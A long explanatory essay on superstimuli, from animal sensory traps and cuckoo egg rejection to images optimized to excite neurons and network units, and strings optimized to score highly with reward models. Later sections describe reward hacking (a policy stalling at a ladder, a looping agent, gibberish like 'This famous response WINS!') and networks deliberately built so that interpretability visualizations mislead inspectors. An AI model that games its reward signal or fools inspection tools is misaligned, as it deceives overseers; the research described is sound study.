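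The jellyfish *Olindias formosus*, which lives in shallow water off Japan, has bands near the tips of its tentacles that glow green under blue light. To find out whether the bands attract prey, Haddock and Dunn (2015), in *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, put young rockfish in a tank with a jellyfish behind a clear barrier. In other trials, the space behind the barrier was empty or held a pale dome about the size and shape of the jellyfish but without tentacles. They ran 17 trials of 15 minutes for each combination of object and blue, yellow or white light, and counted how often a fish rushed at the barrier.

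Under blue light, the fish attacked nearly seven times as often when the jellyfish was present as when the dome was present or the space was empty. Under yellow light, which does not make the bands glow, and white light, which hides the glow, the jellyfish made no significant difference. So neither the blue light nor the tentacles alone was enough to increase attacks. Haddock and Dunn did not use the tank to test a glowing object without a jellyfish, but they shone a green laser pointer onto coral reefs by day. Wrasses and goatfish chased the dot for many minutes, over many metres, and bit at it.

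Haddock and Dunn call the glow a supernormal stimulus, but they did not compare it with the fishes' ordinary prey. Their experiment shows that the lure works, but does not show that it attracts fish more than real food does. Fish may have good reason to investigate bright spots, because algae glow red under blue light, and so can the guts of animals that have eaten them. In one video, a goatfish stretched its barbels, which carry taste sensors, towards the laser dot, apparently to check whether it was food.

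The fish that chased the dot for minutes could have learned from their failed bites, but apparently did not, or not quickly. A fish that bites a jellyfish's lure may not survive to learn from the mistake. Selection can still act against the response, but only if fish lose more to lures than they gain by investigating other bright spots.

### Preferences older than the signal

In sexual signals, too, the response may have existed before the signal. Male túngara frogs of Central America make a whining call and can add short "chucks" to it. The biologist Michael Ryan found that females prefer calls with chucks. Females of related species share this preference, even where the males never add chucks.

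In 1990, Alexandra Basolo reported a similar result in fish. Male platyfish lack the long tail-fin extension, or sword, of their close relatives the swordtails, but female platyfish preferred males that Basolo had fitted with artificial swords.

Biologists count evolutionary changes to infer whether a preference or a signal came first. Suppose two related species both have the preference, but only one has the signal. If the preference arose once, before the species split, and the signal arose once, after the split, only two changes occurred. Three changes occurred if the preference arose separately in each species, or if the common ancestor had both the preference and the signal and one species later lost the signal. The first history requires the fewest changes, so biologists conclude that the preference came before the signal.

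The first history requires only one fewer change than the alternative, and ornaments may be easy to lose, for example where they attract predators. Critics of the swordtail work used a later family tree to argue that the ancestors of platyfish had swords. Basolo answered by finding the same preference in *Priapella*, a more distant relative that also has no sword. A preference found only in the species with the signal is ambiguous too. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* (Welsh, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) mentions a wasp in which males evolved a new pheromone that attracts females of their own species but not those of a sister species. The preference may have evolved after the pheromone, or the sister species may have had the preference and lost it.

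Some studies have also been criticized for treating each species as independent evidence. Five species that inherited a preference from one recent ancestor provide little more evidence than one species does. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, therefore included the family tree in their statistical model. About a quarter of the 134 species in this family of seed-eating birds have white dots on their plumage, often in both sexes. Mizuno and Soma asked whether a liking for dots existed before the plumage dots evolved, perhaps because it helped birds find seeds.

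Mizuno and Soma tested 95 birds of 12 species, none of which had bred. Each bird spent an hour with two pieces of paper, one printed with white dots and the other with white stripes, and an observer counted how often it gazed at each. Hungry birds directed an estimated 61.5% of their gazes at the dots. For fed birds the estimate was 56.1%, which was not reliably above half. Whether a species had dots or ate whitish insects such as termites made no significant difference. Mizuno and Soma estimated a 62.2% probability that the family's common ancestor preferred dots when hungry.

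Those odds are less than two to one, so the study only weakly supports an ancient preference. The link with hunger is also uncertain, because every bird was hungry on the first day and fed on the second, when the patterns were less new. When Mizuno and Soma left out three species for which they had birds of only one sex, the preference was also reliable in fed birds.

Gazing is also weaker evidence of wanting something than choosing it as a mate or trying to eat it, because a bird can look at something just because it is easy to notice. Mizuno and Soma assume that finches see well enough not to mistake printed dots for food. If they are right, the gazing finches are not making the kind of error a male wasp makes when it mistakes an orchid for a female.

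### What receivers do next

A receiver that loses by responding can evolve a higher threshold, so that only a stronger signal sets off the response. This gives signallers a reason to exaggerate further, and the receivers' threshold may rise again. (Developers who retrain a reward model on answers that fooled it can start a similar cycle.)

*Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) summarizes how a sensory trap may have become an honest signal in splitfins, a group of freshwater fish. Males have a yellow band on the tail that resembles a damselfly larva, which females eat. When females respond to the band as food, they become less efficient at catching real larvae. In some species, females have evolved a higher threshold for responding to the band, and males have evolved a more conspicuous band. Eventually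 females stopped treating the band as food but went on using it to choose mates. A bright band takes resources to produce, so it gives females some information about the male's condition.

A female splitfin that snaps at a male's tail band and then leaves to feed elsewhere has probably made an error, but one that no longer snaps at the band and still prefers males that have it is treating it as a feature of a mate. Her preference began as a feeding response that males exploited, so the origin of a response is a poor guide to its current function.

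Male sea lampreys seem to attract females by exploiting a response that first evolved for finding habitat. Before they spawn, adults swim up streams and follow the odour of larvae that live there, a sign of good habitat for young. The odour contains a bile acid called 3kPZS. Mature males also release 3kPZS, and it attracts females that are ready to spawn. Some other lamprey species have 3kPZS in their larval odour but do not use it in courtship, which suggests that the response to larvae came first.

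Females ready to spawn have at most about a week to find a mate before they die, so they can't spare time to follow larvae. They distinguish larvae from males by a second chemical, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males release far less, and enough PZS cancels the attraction. Fissette and colleagues asked whether females also make this distinction earlier, during migration.

They put electronic tags on migrating females and released them at night in a Michigan river, about 250 metres below the head of an island that splits the stream in two. They added chemicals to one or both channels, and antennas recorded which channel each fish entered. The females were attracted to a mixture with ten times as much PZS as 3kPZS, as in larval odour. They were also attracted to one with a hundred times as much 3kPZS as PZS, as in male odour. When the researchers put one mixture in each channel,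 the females showed no reliable preference.

Only 31 fish entered a channel in that last comparison. By a simple calculation, a test that small would miss a real preference of 65 to 35 more often than not. The females also preferred the complete natural odour of larvae to that of males. Fissette and colleagues think other attractive chemicals in the larval odour explain this, but they accept that migrating females might tell the two sources apart by a molecule other than PZS.

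If the result holds, lampreys discriminate only when they need to. A migrating female that follows a male's scent still ends up in a stream where lampreys spawn, and she is not yet able to mate, so the error does her little harm. The female splitfin's error deprives her of food, and her feeding response changed.

A receiver can also accept a new signal without preferring it. Welsh and colleagues studied the Pacific field cricket, which people probably carried from Polynesia to Hawaii about 1,500 years ago. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds singing males by ear and leaves larvae that eat them alive. In the past 20 years or so, several new kinds of male have appeared, some silent and others with quieter songs that the fly is less likely to detect. A female that accepted only the usual song should ignore these males.

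Welsh and colleagues played a typical song and two new songs, "rattling" and "purring", to wild-caught females from Australia, French Polynesia and Hawaii. Only 5.4% of Australian females approached the rattling song, compared with 46.6% of Hawaiian females. But Hawaiian females also liked the typical song best, and approached it more often than the other females did. When the researchers raised females from all three regions in silence, the regional differences disappeared, mainly because Australian and Polynesian females became much less choosy. They infer that females in the ancestral populations become less choosy when males are hard to find, and that Hawaiian females have lost this flexibility and are now always responsive.

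Hawaiian females also walked further when no song was playing. More wandering could bring a female close enough to hear a quiet male, whichever songs she prefers. In this case, females seem to approach the new signal because they have few alternatives and move around readily, not because they have a hidden preference for rattling males.

### Why a response persists

If a response to an exploitative signal lasts for thousands of generations, it is tempting to conclude that the animal must get something it wants. But selection may simply have had no effective way to change it. Frame and Servedio modelled a population in which females prefer conspicuous males, and asked whether a gene that strengthens or weakens the preference would spread. They assumed that the preference has no direct cost or benefit to females, so the gene can spread only by being inherited together with a successful male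 colour. Its rate of spread depends on

D = x₁x₄ − x₂x₃

Here x₁ is the share of individuals with the common colour gene and the ordinary preference gene, and x₄ is the share with the rare colour gene and the new preference gene. The other two terms are the shares with the mixed combinations. If the rare colour gene and the new preference gene each have a frequency of 0.1% and always occur together, D is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. If they often occur apart, D is even smaller. In the simulations, the frequency of the new preference gene rose by no more than 0.0025 in 10,000 generations. The strength of the preference did not evolve in most of the more complex simulated habitats either. A bias that does not reduce survival or reproduction can therefore persist whether or not any organism benefits from it.

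In other cases errors are harmful, but avoiding them does more harm. Davies calculated this for reed warblers that find an odd egg in the nest. The table shows how many of their own eggs the warblers keep and can raise on average if cuckoo eggs resemble theirs.

| What the warblers do | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4.0 | 0 |
| Reject the egg that looks odd | 3.6 | 1.75 |

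Rejecting warblers pick the wrong egg 30% of the time, so they sometimes throw out their own eggs when there is no cuckoo egg. If p is the chance that a nest contains a cuckoo egg, the two policies do equally well when

4(1 − p) = 3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p

This gives p = 0.19. Cuckoos parasitize about 6% of reed warbler nests across Britain, so most warblers do better to accept. In experiments, they accepted 97% of model eggs that resembled their own.

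Davies and his colleagues then placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, and the warblers rejected the same kind of egg 56% of the time. This comes close to the knowledge test. The birds had new evidence about where the egg might have come from, but it looked the same, so a liking for it would not explain the change. The warblers seem to be on guard against foreign eggs and to accept most of them because they cannot be sure which eggs are foreign. But a mechanism that becomes more sensitive at the sight of a cuckoo would give the same result without the bird drawing any conclusion about the egg.

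Reed warblers' caution also varies with the risk of parasitism. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, found that British populations with more cuckoos rejected model eggs more often. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, parasitism fell from 22% of nests in 1985 to between 2% and 6% a decade later. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of eggs unlike their own fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual birds probably adjust their behaviour.

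Some receivers may not have had time to evolve a defence. In North America, forest clearing brought brown-headed cowbirds, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests, into contact with new hosts. Davies reports that species with a long history of exposure reject cowbird eggs more than recently exposed species do, even after researchers account for how much each host loses to the parasite. Rejection is strongest where the losses are greatest among the old hosts, but the new hosts show no such pattern. If accepting the eggs were always the best policy, the length of exposure would not affect rejection.

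The acceptance of cuckoo chicks is harder to explain, because a cuckoo looks nothing like a warbler. The biologist Arnon Lotem suggested that learning to recognize chicks would be dangerous. A bird whose first brood was a lone cuckoo would learn that chicks look like cuckoos, and would reject its own young ever after. Suppose that a pair breeds three times, has four young in each normal brood and finds a cuckoo in one nest in five. If it accepts every chick, it raises 3 × 0.8 × 4 = 9.6 young on average. If it learns from its first brood and then abandons anything different, it raises

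0.8 × (4 + 2 × 0.8 × 4) = 8.3

To make up the difference, the pair would have to raise four young in a replacement nest every time it abandoned a cuckoo. So even a pair that wants only its own young could do worse by learning to recognize them.

This argument cannot apply to every host, because Kilner and her colleagues later discovered, to their surprise, that some Australian birds reject cuckoo chicks. Kilner told Sridhar that researchers still did not know exactly why reed warblers don't reject them.

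## Images optimized to excite a neuron or a network unit

An experimenter who builds a dummy has to guess which features to exaggerate, but a computer can find them by trial and error. It alters an image repeatedly until a chosen neuron, or a chosen unit in an artificial network, responds more strongly than it does to any photograph. Because these experiments measure only the response of that neuron or unit, they study a detector separately from how the animal or network uses its signal.

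### How the search works

A unit in a vision network takes in numbers from an earlier layer and puts out one number, its activation. Activation maximization is a search for the picture that makes this number as large as possible. If f(x) is the unit's activation when the network receives picture x, the goal is

x* = argmax f(x)

where argmax means the x that gives the highest value of f. Nobody can try every picture, so the search climbs towards better ones. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the standard step:

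x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

The gradient, ∂f/∂x, gives how fast the activation would rise as each pixel became brighter. The program repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, by an amount that depends on the step size η. The network's weights stay fixed. The search ends when small changes no longer raise the activation or when it reaches its step limit, so it may miss an image that produces a much higher activation.

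Left to themselves, such searches often produce pictures that look like noise. Researchers therefore add a prior, a penalty or restriction that favours natural-looking pictures. Suppose a picture has only two ingredients, an amount s of smooth shape and an amount n of fine noise, and the unit's activation is 2s + 3n. With a mild penalty on both ingredients, the search maximizes

2s + 3n − s² − n²

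Starting from a blank picture with η = 0.1, the first step raises s to 0.2 and n to 0.3. The search settles at s = 1 and n = 1.5, where the activation is 6.5. If the researcher penalizes noise ten times as heavily, the search settles at s = 1 and n = 0.15, where the activation is only 2.45. The second picture is mostly smooth shape and looks far more meaningful because the heavier penalty removed most of the noise, but the unit is the same in both searches.

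*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a dilemma. An unconstrained search for images that excite a unit may find "fooling" pictures that resemble nothing natural, while hand-designed constraints may introduce their own biases. Some methods from 2025 search for a text prompt and have an image generator turn it into a picture. The picture usually looks more natural, but it also depends on what the generator learned.

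### Living neurons

Researchers can calculate the gradient for an artificial unit because they know every connection in the network, but they can't do this for a brain. In *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) instead evolved pictures based on neurons' responses. A generator, a network trained to make images, turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. Monkeys kept their eyes on a spot while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and electrodes recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A program started with 40 grey textures. It kept the ten lists whose pictures drew the strongest responses, made 30 new lists by mixing and mutating the more successful ones, and repeated this for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

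In one experiment, a neuron's response to the evolving pictures rose by about 52 spikes a second, while its response to a fixed set of comparison pictures fell by about 16. The final pictures showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish one with dark spots. When the researchers later tested the same neuron with 2,550 ordinary pictures, it responded most to monkeys and monkey faces.

Ponce and colleagues ran 35 such experiments in five monkeys. In 16 of them, the best evolved picture and the best natural one drew reliably different responses, and the evolved picture drew the stronger response in 14 of those. In one of the other two, the neurons responded slightly more to a photograph of an animal-care worker in the mask and gown she usually wore around the monkeys.

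In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used a model of the brain to calculate the gradient. They showed 5,000 photographs to mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual processing in the cortex begins. Overnight, they trained a network to predict each neuron's response and used gradient ascent on that network to design a picture for each of 150 neurons. Over the following days, they showed these pictures to the same neurons. The table gives the results for one mouse in which they also tested other kinds of picture.

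| Comparison picture | Neurons (of 150) with a stronger response to the optimized picture | Reliably stronger | Reliably weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best striped patch of the textbook kind | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural picture, cropped to match | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural picture, uncropped | 102 | 62 | 11 |

Many of the optimized pictures had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, although textbooks describe neurons in this area as tuned to edges at particular angles. Similar patterns do occur in the natural world. When Walker and colleagues searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch that should excite each neuron most, the patches they found often looked strikingly like the optimized pictures.

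MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* (2019) reports a similar experiment by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo in V4, an intermediate visual area. Synthetic pictures made the neurons about 40% more active than natural ones did. The model used to design the pictures was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural pictures, but only about 54% accurate for synthetic ones. A model can therefore find superstimuli for a neuron and still predict poorly how strongly the neuron will respond to them. Overall accuracy can also hide errors at the extremes. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron whose strongest responses were captured better by the model with the worse overall fit.

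Aaron Batista, a bioengineer who was not involved in the V4 experiment, told MIT News that it was as if the neuron had met "the stimulus it had always been searching for". This applies the preference reading to a single cell, and it can only be a metaphor, because the neuron doesn't move the eyes or choose the next picture, and a computer carried out the search.

### More than a million photographs

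An optimized picture's advantage over natural ones depends on how many natural ones the researchers test. For two of their monkeys, Ponce and colleagues used a comparison set of only 108 pictures. With more photographs, they might have found one that excited the neurons as much as the evolved picture did.

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, tested the breeding method on artificial units, for which they could try all 1,431,167 photographs in the standard ImageNet collection. For one unit in the output layer of the network CaffeNet, the best photograph produced an activation of 40.55. The method bred a picture that produced 72.42, 79% more, after trying only 10,000 pictures.

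Xiao and Kreiman tested the method on seven networks, and for the vast majority of units it produced a picture that excited the unit more than any photograph in their collection did. For a unit that detects loudspeakers, the best photograph showed a loudspeaker, while the method's picture had features resembling one but no realistic object. Experiments on animals usually show a neuron between 100 and 10,000 photographs, and Xiao and Kreiman estimated that the best of that many would excite a unit much less than the best in the full collection. Published figures for living neurons therefore probably overstate the gap between optimized and natural pictures. If neurons resemble these units, though, showing more photographs would not close the gap.

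### One neuron, two best pictures

The breeding method has a prior too, because the search can only find pictures that the generator can make. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) measured the effect by running two searches at once for the same recording site in a monkey's brain. One search used a generator that tends to produce textures, and the other used a generator that produces realistic objects. The table shows how often each search reliably increased firing.

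| Visual area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher with only the object generator might have concluded that no image would excite the V1 neurons much more than the search's starting images did. A failure to find a superstimulus can result from the limits of the search rather than the properties of the detector.

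In the late area, the two searches often reached similar firing rates with very different pictures. At one site, the texture generator ended with a brown curved surface, and the object generator ended with a bird-like creature on grass, with a similar curved edge in its neck. Someone who saw only the second picture might have concluded that the site detected birds.

This also bears on whether a neuron signals one thing or several. A visual neuron that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge either signals several unrelated things or responds to some small feature that all three share. Wang and Ponce favour shared features, because the two pictures from one site resembled each other more than pictures from different sites did. The difference was small, at 0.414 against 0.397 on one measure of similarity, and they accept that a neuron might still signal unrelated things at certain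 moments after a picture appears.

They also changed the best picture step by step in many directions and measured the firing. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected firing showed a peak, and 12% showed a steady rise or fall. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. The same kind of neuron can therefore show a peak, as Hanson's pigeons did, or a gradient that keeps rising, as the rats trained on noise did, depending on how close the test pictures are to the one that excites it most.

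Even an image that truly excites a neuron the most leaves out much of what the neuron responds to, because many other images may excite it almost as much. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used the same cycle of recording, modelling and testing as Walker and colleagues to study invariance, the ways an image can change without changing a neuron's response.

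### A predicted face area

The optimized image described in the first section, which drove a simulated face area about four times as hard as a photograph, came from a model of a whole brain. The model takes in video and predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the human cortex, as a brain scanner would measure it. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* optimized still pictures for seven regions. Each search tried to raise predicted activity in the target region while keeping it low elsewhere, since otherwise the search tended to find pictures that excited many regions at once. These are the predictions for the face area:

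| Picture | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized picture | 0.339 |

The fourfold difference comes from a comparison with a single photograph of a face, and another face might have scored higher. Nobody has shown the optimized picture to a person in a scanner, so the result applies only to the model.

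The researchers avoided image generators because a generator trained on faces might produce a face regardless of what the region responds to. Their searches still produced eyes, noses and mouths for the face area, which is reasonable evidence that the model had learned something about faces without being told that this region responds to them. But when the search could also use colour, it covered the face with fine pink and teal texture, and the predicted activity barely changed (0.343). The highest-scoring picture was also not clearly the most face-like. The paper warns that anyone who infers what a region "really encodes" from such extremes may be describing quirks of the model.

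Optimizing still images to excite a region that responds to motion produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The model had apparently learned visual signs of motion that also occur in still images. As with the frog and the pellet, its response to a streaky picture is a mistake if the signal represents moving things, but not if it represents signs of motion.

### Do the pictures explain the unit?

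If an optimized picture shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be better at predicting the unit's response to other pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using units from Inception V1, a network trained to label photographs. Participants studied pictures that excited a unit strongly or hardly at all, then guessed which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing optimized pictures and 92% after seeing natural photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

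The new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task fairly easy. This may also have favoured the natural examples, because participants could match one photograph to another without knowing which part the unit responded to. Dogs' eyes usually appear on dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face, but an optimized picture might.

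In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images help people predict how a change to a photograph affects a unit's activation. They took photographs that strongly excited a unit and made two versions of each, one with a plain square placed where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the version that excited the unit more. Those who had seen optimized images were right about 67% of the time, and those who had seen natural, blurred or mixed examples were right 66% to 67% of the time. Participants who had seen no examples were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object would reduce the activation most.

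Optimized images helped people predict a unit's response, but were no more helpful than ordinary photographs for understanding what caused it. Both experiments used the same older network and a 2017 method for generating the images, so they don't show how well newer methods would work.

### Networks built to mislead

A network can also have optimized pictures that are unrelated to its normal behaviour. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built such networks deliberately. In one, they started with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from the synthetic pictures that arise during a search. Let F and D be the activations of the feather and doughnut units, and let E be 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. They wired up a new unit whose activation amounts to

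A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is larger than D or F ever gets. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic picture, the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its best picture produces a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the network's last layer, and its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the wiring, they could make the search produce the Mona Lisa. A second method needed no classifier. Because optimized pictures usually excite units far more than any photograph does, the researchers added parts that stay inactive until the activation exceeds its natural range. All 512 units in one layer of another network then had nearly identical optimized pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

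A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an inspector, though Geirhos and colleagues think this would rarely be plausible. They were more concerned about networks that nobody has manipulated. If an optimized picture of a cat shows how a network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. They found that optimized pictures and photographs activated largely different units in an unmanipulated network.

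They also proved that optimized pictures can't be guaranteed to be reliable for a network about which we know nothing else. The basic difficulty is easy to see with two imaginary units:

| Input | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 10 | 1 |
| Photograph of a car | 1 | 10 |
| Optimized picture | 50 | 50 |

Both units have the same optimized picture, but one responds mainly to dogs and the other to cars. The ordering test would distinguish them because it compares responses to natural inputs. Ponce and colleagues ran a version of this test on monkeys' neurons, using an artificial network to find natural photographs that resembled each evolved picture. The closest matches drew stronger responses than photographs the network rated as less similar, so the evolved pictures gave some information about how the neurons respond to ordinary scenes.

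### Patterns that people cannot see

A picture that looks like noise to a person may still contain something useful to a network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a training set from adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a dog changed slightly to make a network label it "cat". They gave each image the label that the changes were designed to produce, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set recognized cats and the other kinds of object in ordinary photographs far more often than chance.

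The new network could not have learned what cats look like from the visible dogs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the slight changes contained patterns that people don't notice but that also occur in real photographs of cats and help identify them. The linear account of adversarial examples explains how tiny changes can add up to a large one. This experiment suggests that a network's weights favour those particular changes because responding to them helped the network label its training photographs.

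This weakens a simple version of the error reading, in which the first network's response to the altered dog is a malfunction. "Cat" is the wrong label for a dog, but the network was responding as trained to a real sign of cats, which someone had added to an image of a dog. The beer bottle may have misled the male beetle in the same way, by being glossy like a female.

Some adversarial examples do seem to be simply flaws. In a published reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed image changes that fooled one network but did not fool others. A new network trained on the changed images learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. This suggests checking whether an optimized picture also excites the corresponding units in separately trained networks. If it does, the picture is more likely to contain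 a real regularity than a quirk of one network.

Another reply, by Eric Wallace, showed that a network can learn to label photographs fairly well when trained only on another network's mistakes on unaltered photographs. The wrong labels may therefore carry some of what the first network had learned. If so, learning from mislabelled adversarial images is a special case of a more general effect, and is weaker evidence for any particular hidden pattern.

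### From a detector to an objective

An optimized image is, at best, evidence about a detector, because it is one input that excites a neuron or unit very strongly, given a particular generator, penalty and starting point. The strong response could come from a useful hidden pattern or from a flaw. Either way, it doesn't show that the animal or network wants to see the image.

Ponce and colleagues' monkeys could not choose which picture came next. Each session lasted only as long as the monkey was willing to keep looking at the spot, but the program mixed evolved and comparison pictures together, so this willingness is weak evidence of which kind the monkey preferred. An extension of the experiment could let a monkey press one button for an evolved picture and another for a photograph that excites the same neuron less. If it chose the evolved picture, the experimenter could swap the buttons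 or require more presses, as in the cost test. The photographs would have to be equally unfamiliar, because a monkey might work hard for the evolved picture just out of curiosity about something new.

In an artificial agent, researchers can also trace the unit's signal to the part that chooses actions. The unit may have no influence on those actions, as with the CoinRun critic. To test this, researchers could raise and lower the unit's activation and see whether the agent heads somewhere else. They would keep the activation within the range that ordinary pictures produce, to avoid disrupting the rest of the network.

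Suppose the agent turns towards whatever excites the unit. It might be seeking dogs and using the unit to recognize them, or it might be seeking anything that looks a certain way. Researchers could put the optimized picture at the end of one corridor and a real dog at the end of another, then give the agent separate information about which is which. If the agent was seeking dogs and had mistaken the picture for one, it should change course. If it kept going to the picture, and found another way there when a door was shut, the picture would be better evidence of its objective than the unit's activation alone.

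## Responses optimized to please a reward model

Researchers can search for the answer that a reward model scores highest, much as they search for the picture that most excites a neuron. Because developers train chatbots to raise this score, an answer that scores far higher than its quality warrants can also spoil a training run.

### From choices to scores

If r(A) and r(B) are a reward model's scores for two answers to the same question, the usual assumption is that a person comparing them chooses A with probability

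P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and an answer that is 2 points ahead has an 88% chance. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, calls this relationship between scores and probabilities the logit choice model. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log P(chosen over rejected).

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so a score of 9 means little by itself. The formula also sets no limit on the gap between two scores. If 88 people in 100 prefer A to B, a gap of about 2 fits best. But if people chose the longer answer in every pair, a wider gap would always fit better, and the data would not show at what length an answer becomes tedious. The score could keep rising for answers longer than any in the data, as the rats' response to louder noise did.

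The comparisons also cover very few of the possible answers. Language models build text from tokens, which are words, word fragments and symbols. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^510 different 100-token answers. A hundred thousand comparisons include at most 200,000 answers, and there is little reason to expect the highest-scoring answer to be among these or to resemble them.

A reward model can also mislead even when it predicts people's choices well. Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A policy trained on the resulting reward model stalled at the top of the ladder. People prefer clips that show progress towards a goal, and the fitted model rewarded the progress itself.

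Even a small error of this kind can produce a bad policy. Suppose reaching a goal earns 100, each step spent in the state just before it earns −1, and the agent must wait 100 steps after reaching the goal before trying again. Each loop takes 102 steps and earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 a step. If the reward model scores the state before the goal at +5 instead of −1, the loop appears to earn 1.03 a step, but staying in that state appears to earn 5. The policy with the highest score therefore stays there forever and actually earns −1 a step, the worst possible result.

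### Every possible one-word answer

A reward model's vocabulary is small enough to test every token, whereas a search for the best picture may miss it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Those built on Meta's Llama 3 had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 had about 256,000. The table shows some of the best and worst tokens for two models from the same developer.

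| Reward model | Among the best | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder", "HOPE" | slurs, "Hitler", "murderers", "ransomware" |
| Built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" | ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists", ".startswith" |

("Sonder" is a word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The items that begin with a full stop are fragments of computer code.)

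Longer answers are too numerous to try one by one, so Christian and colleagues used an optimizer that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The Gemma-based model had scored "LOVE" at 4.6. For the same question, it scored `**LIFE.` at 9.4, where the two asterisks mark the start of bold type. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, one search ended with a barely grammatical answer that included "This famous response WINS!" They call such strings linguistic "superstimuli", by analogy with images optimized for vision networks.

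### Values or gaps in the data

The scores seem to combine how good a thing is with how good a reply it makes. If they only ranked things from good to bad, a word that scored well as the best thing ever should score badly as the worst. Christian and colleagues tried both questions and found that pleasant words generally scored higher for "best" and unpleasant words for "worst". But many tokens scored badly on both, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A fragment of code is a bad reply to either question, so its low score is not evidence that code is bad.

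The wording also changed how finely the models distinguished between words. With "best", scores rose more steeply with pleasantness among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones in nine of the ten models. With "worst", the slope was steeper among unpleasant words on average, but in only five of the ten models individually. Developers usually ask people which answer is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may make reward models worse at distinguishing between bad answers, which would be a problem if the aim is to prevent harmful ones.

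The low scores for names of minority groups are probably another result of the data. "Homosexuals" scored near the bottom as the greatest thing ever, and searches for low-scoring strings found "Jews" as an answer to both "greatest" and "worst". A model that simply ranked a group as bad should have scored its name higher as an answer to "worst". Low scores on both questions suggest that the model marks down any mention of the group, perhaps because such words appeared mostly in answers people had rejected as offensive. This isn't conclusive, because people would also rightly reject any group's name as the worst thing ever. Whatever the cause, a chatbot trained on these scores might learn to avoid mentioning the groups at all.

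The researchers compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the volunteers and 6,591st for the models. Agreement averaged 0.29 between models and volunteers and 0.55 between one model and another, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The volunteers saw pictures and were not a representative sample, so some disagreement was likely.

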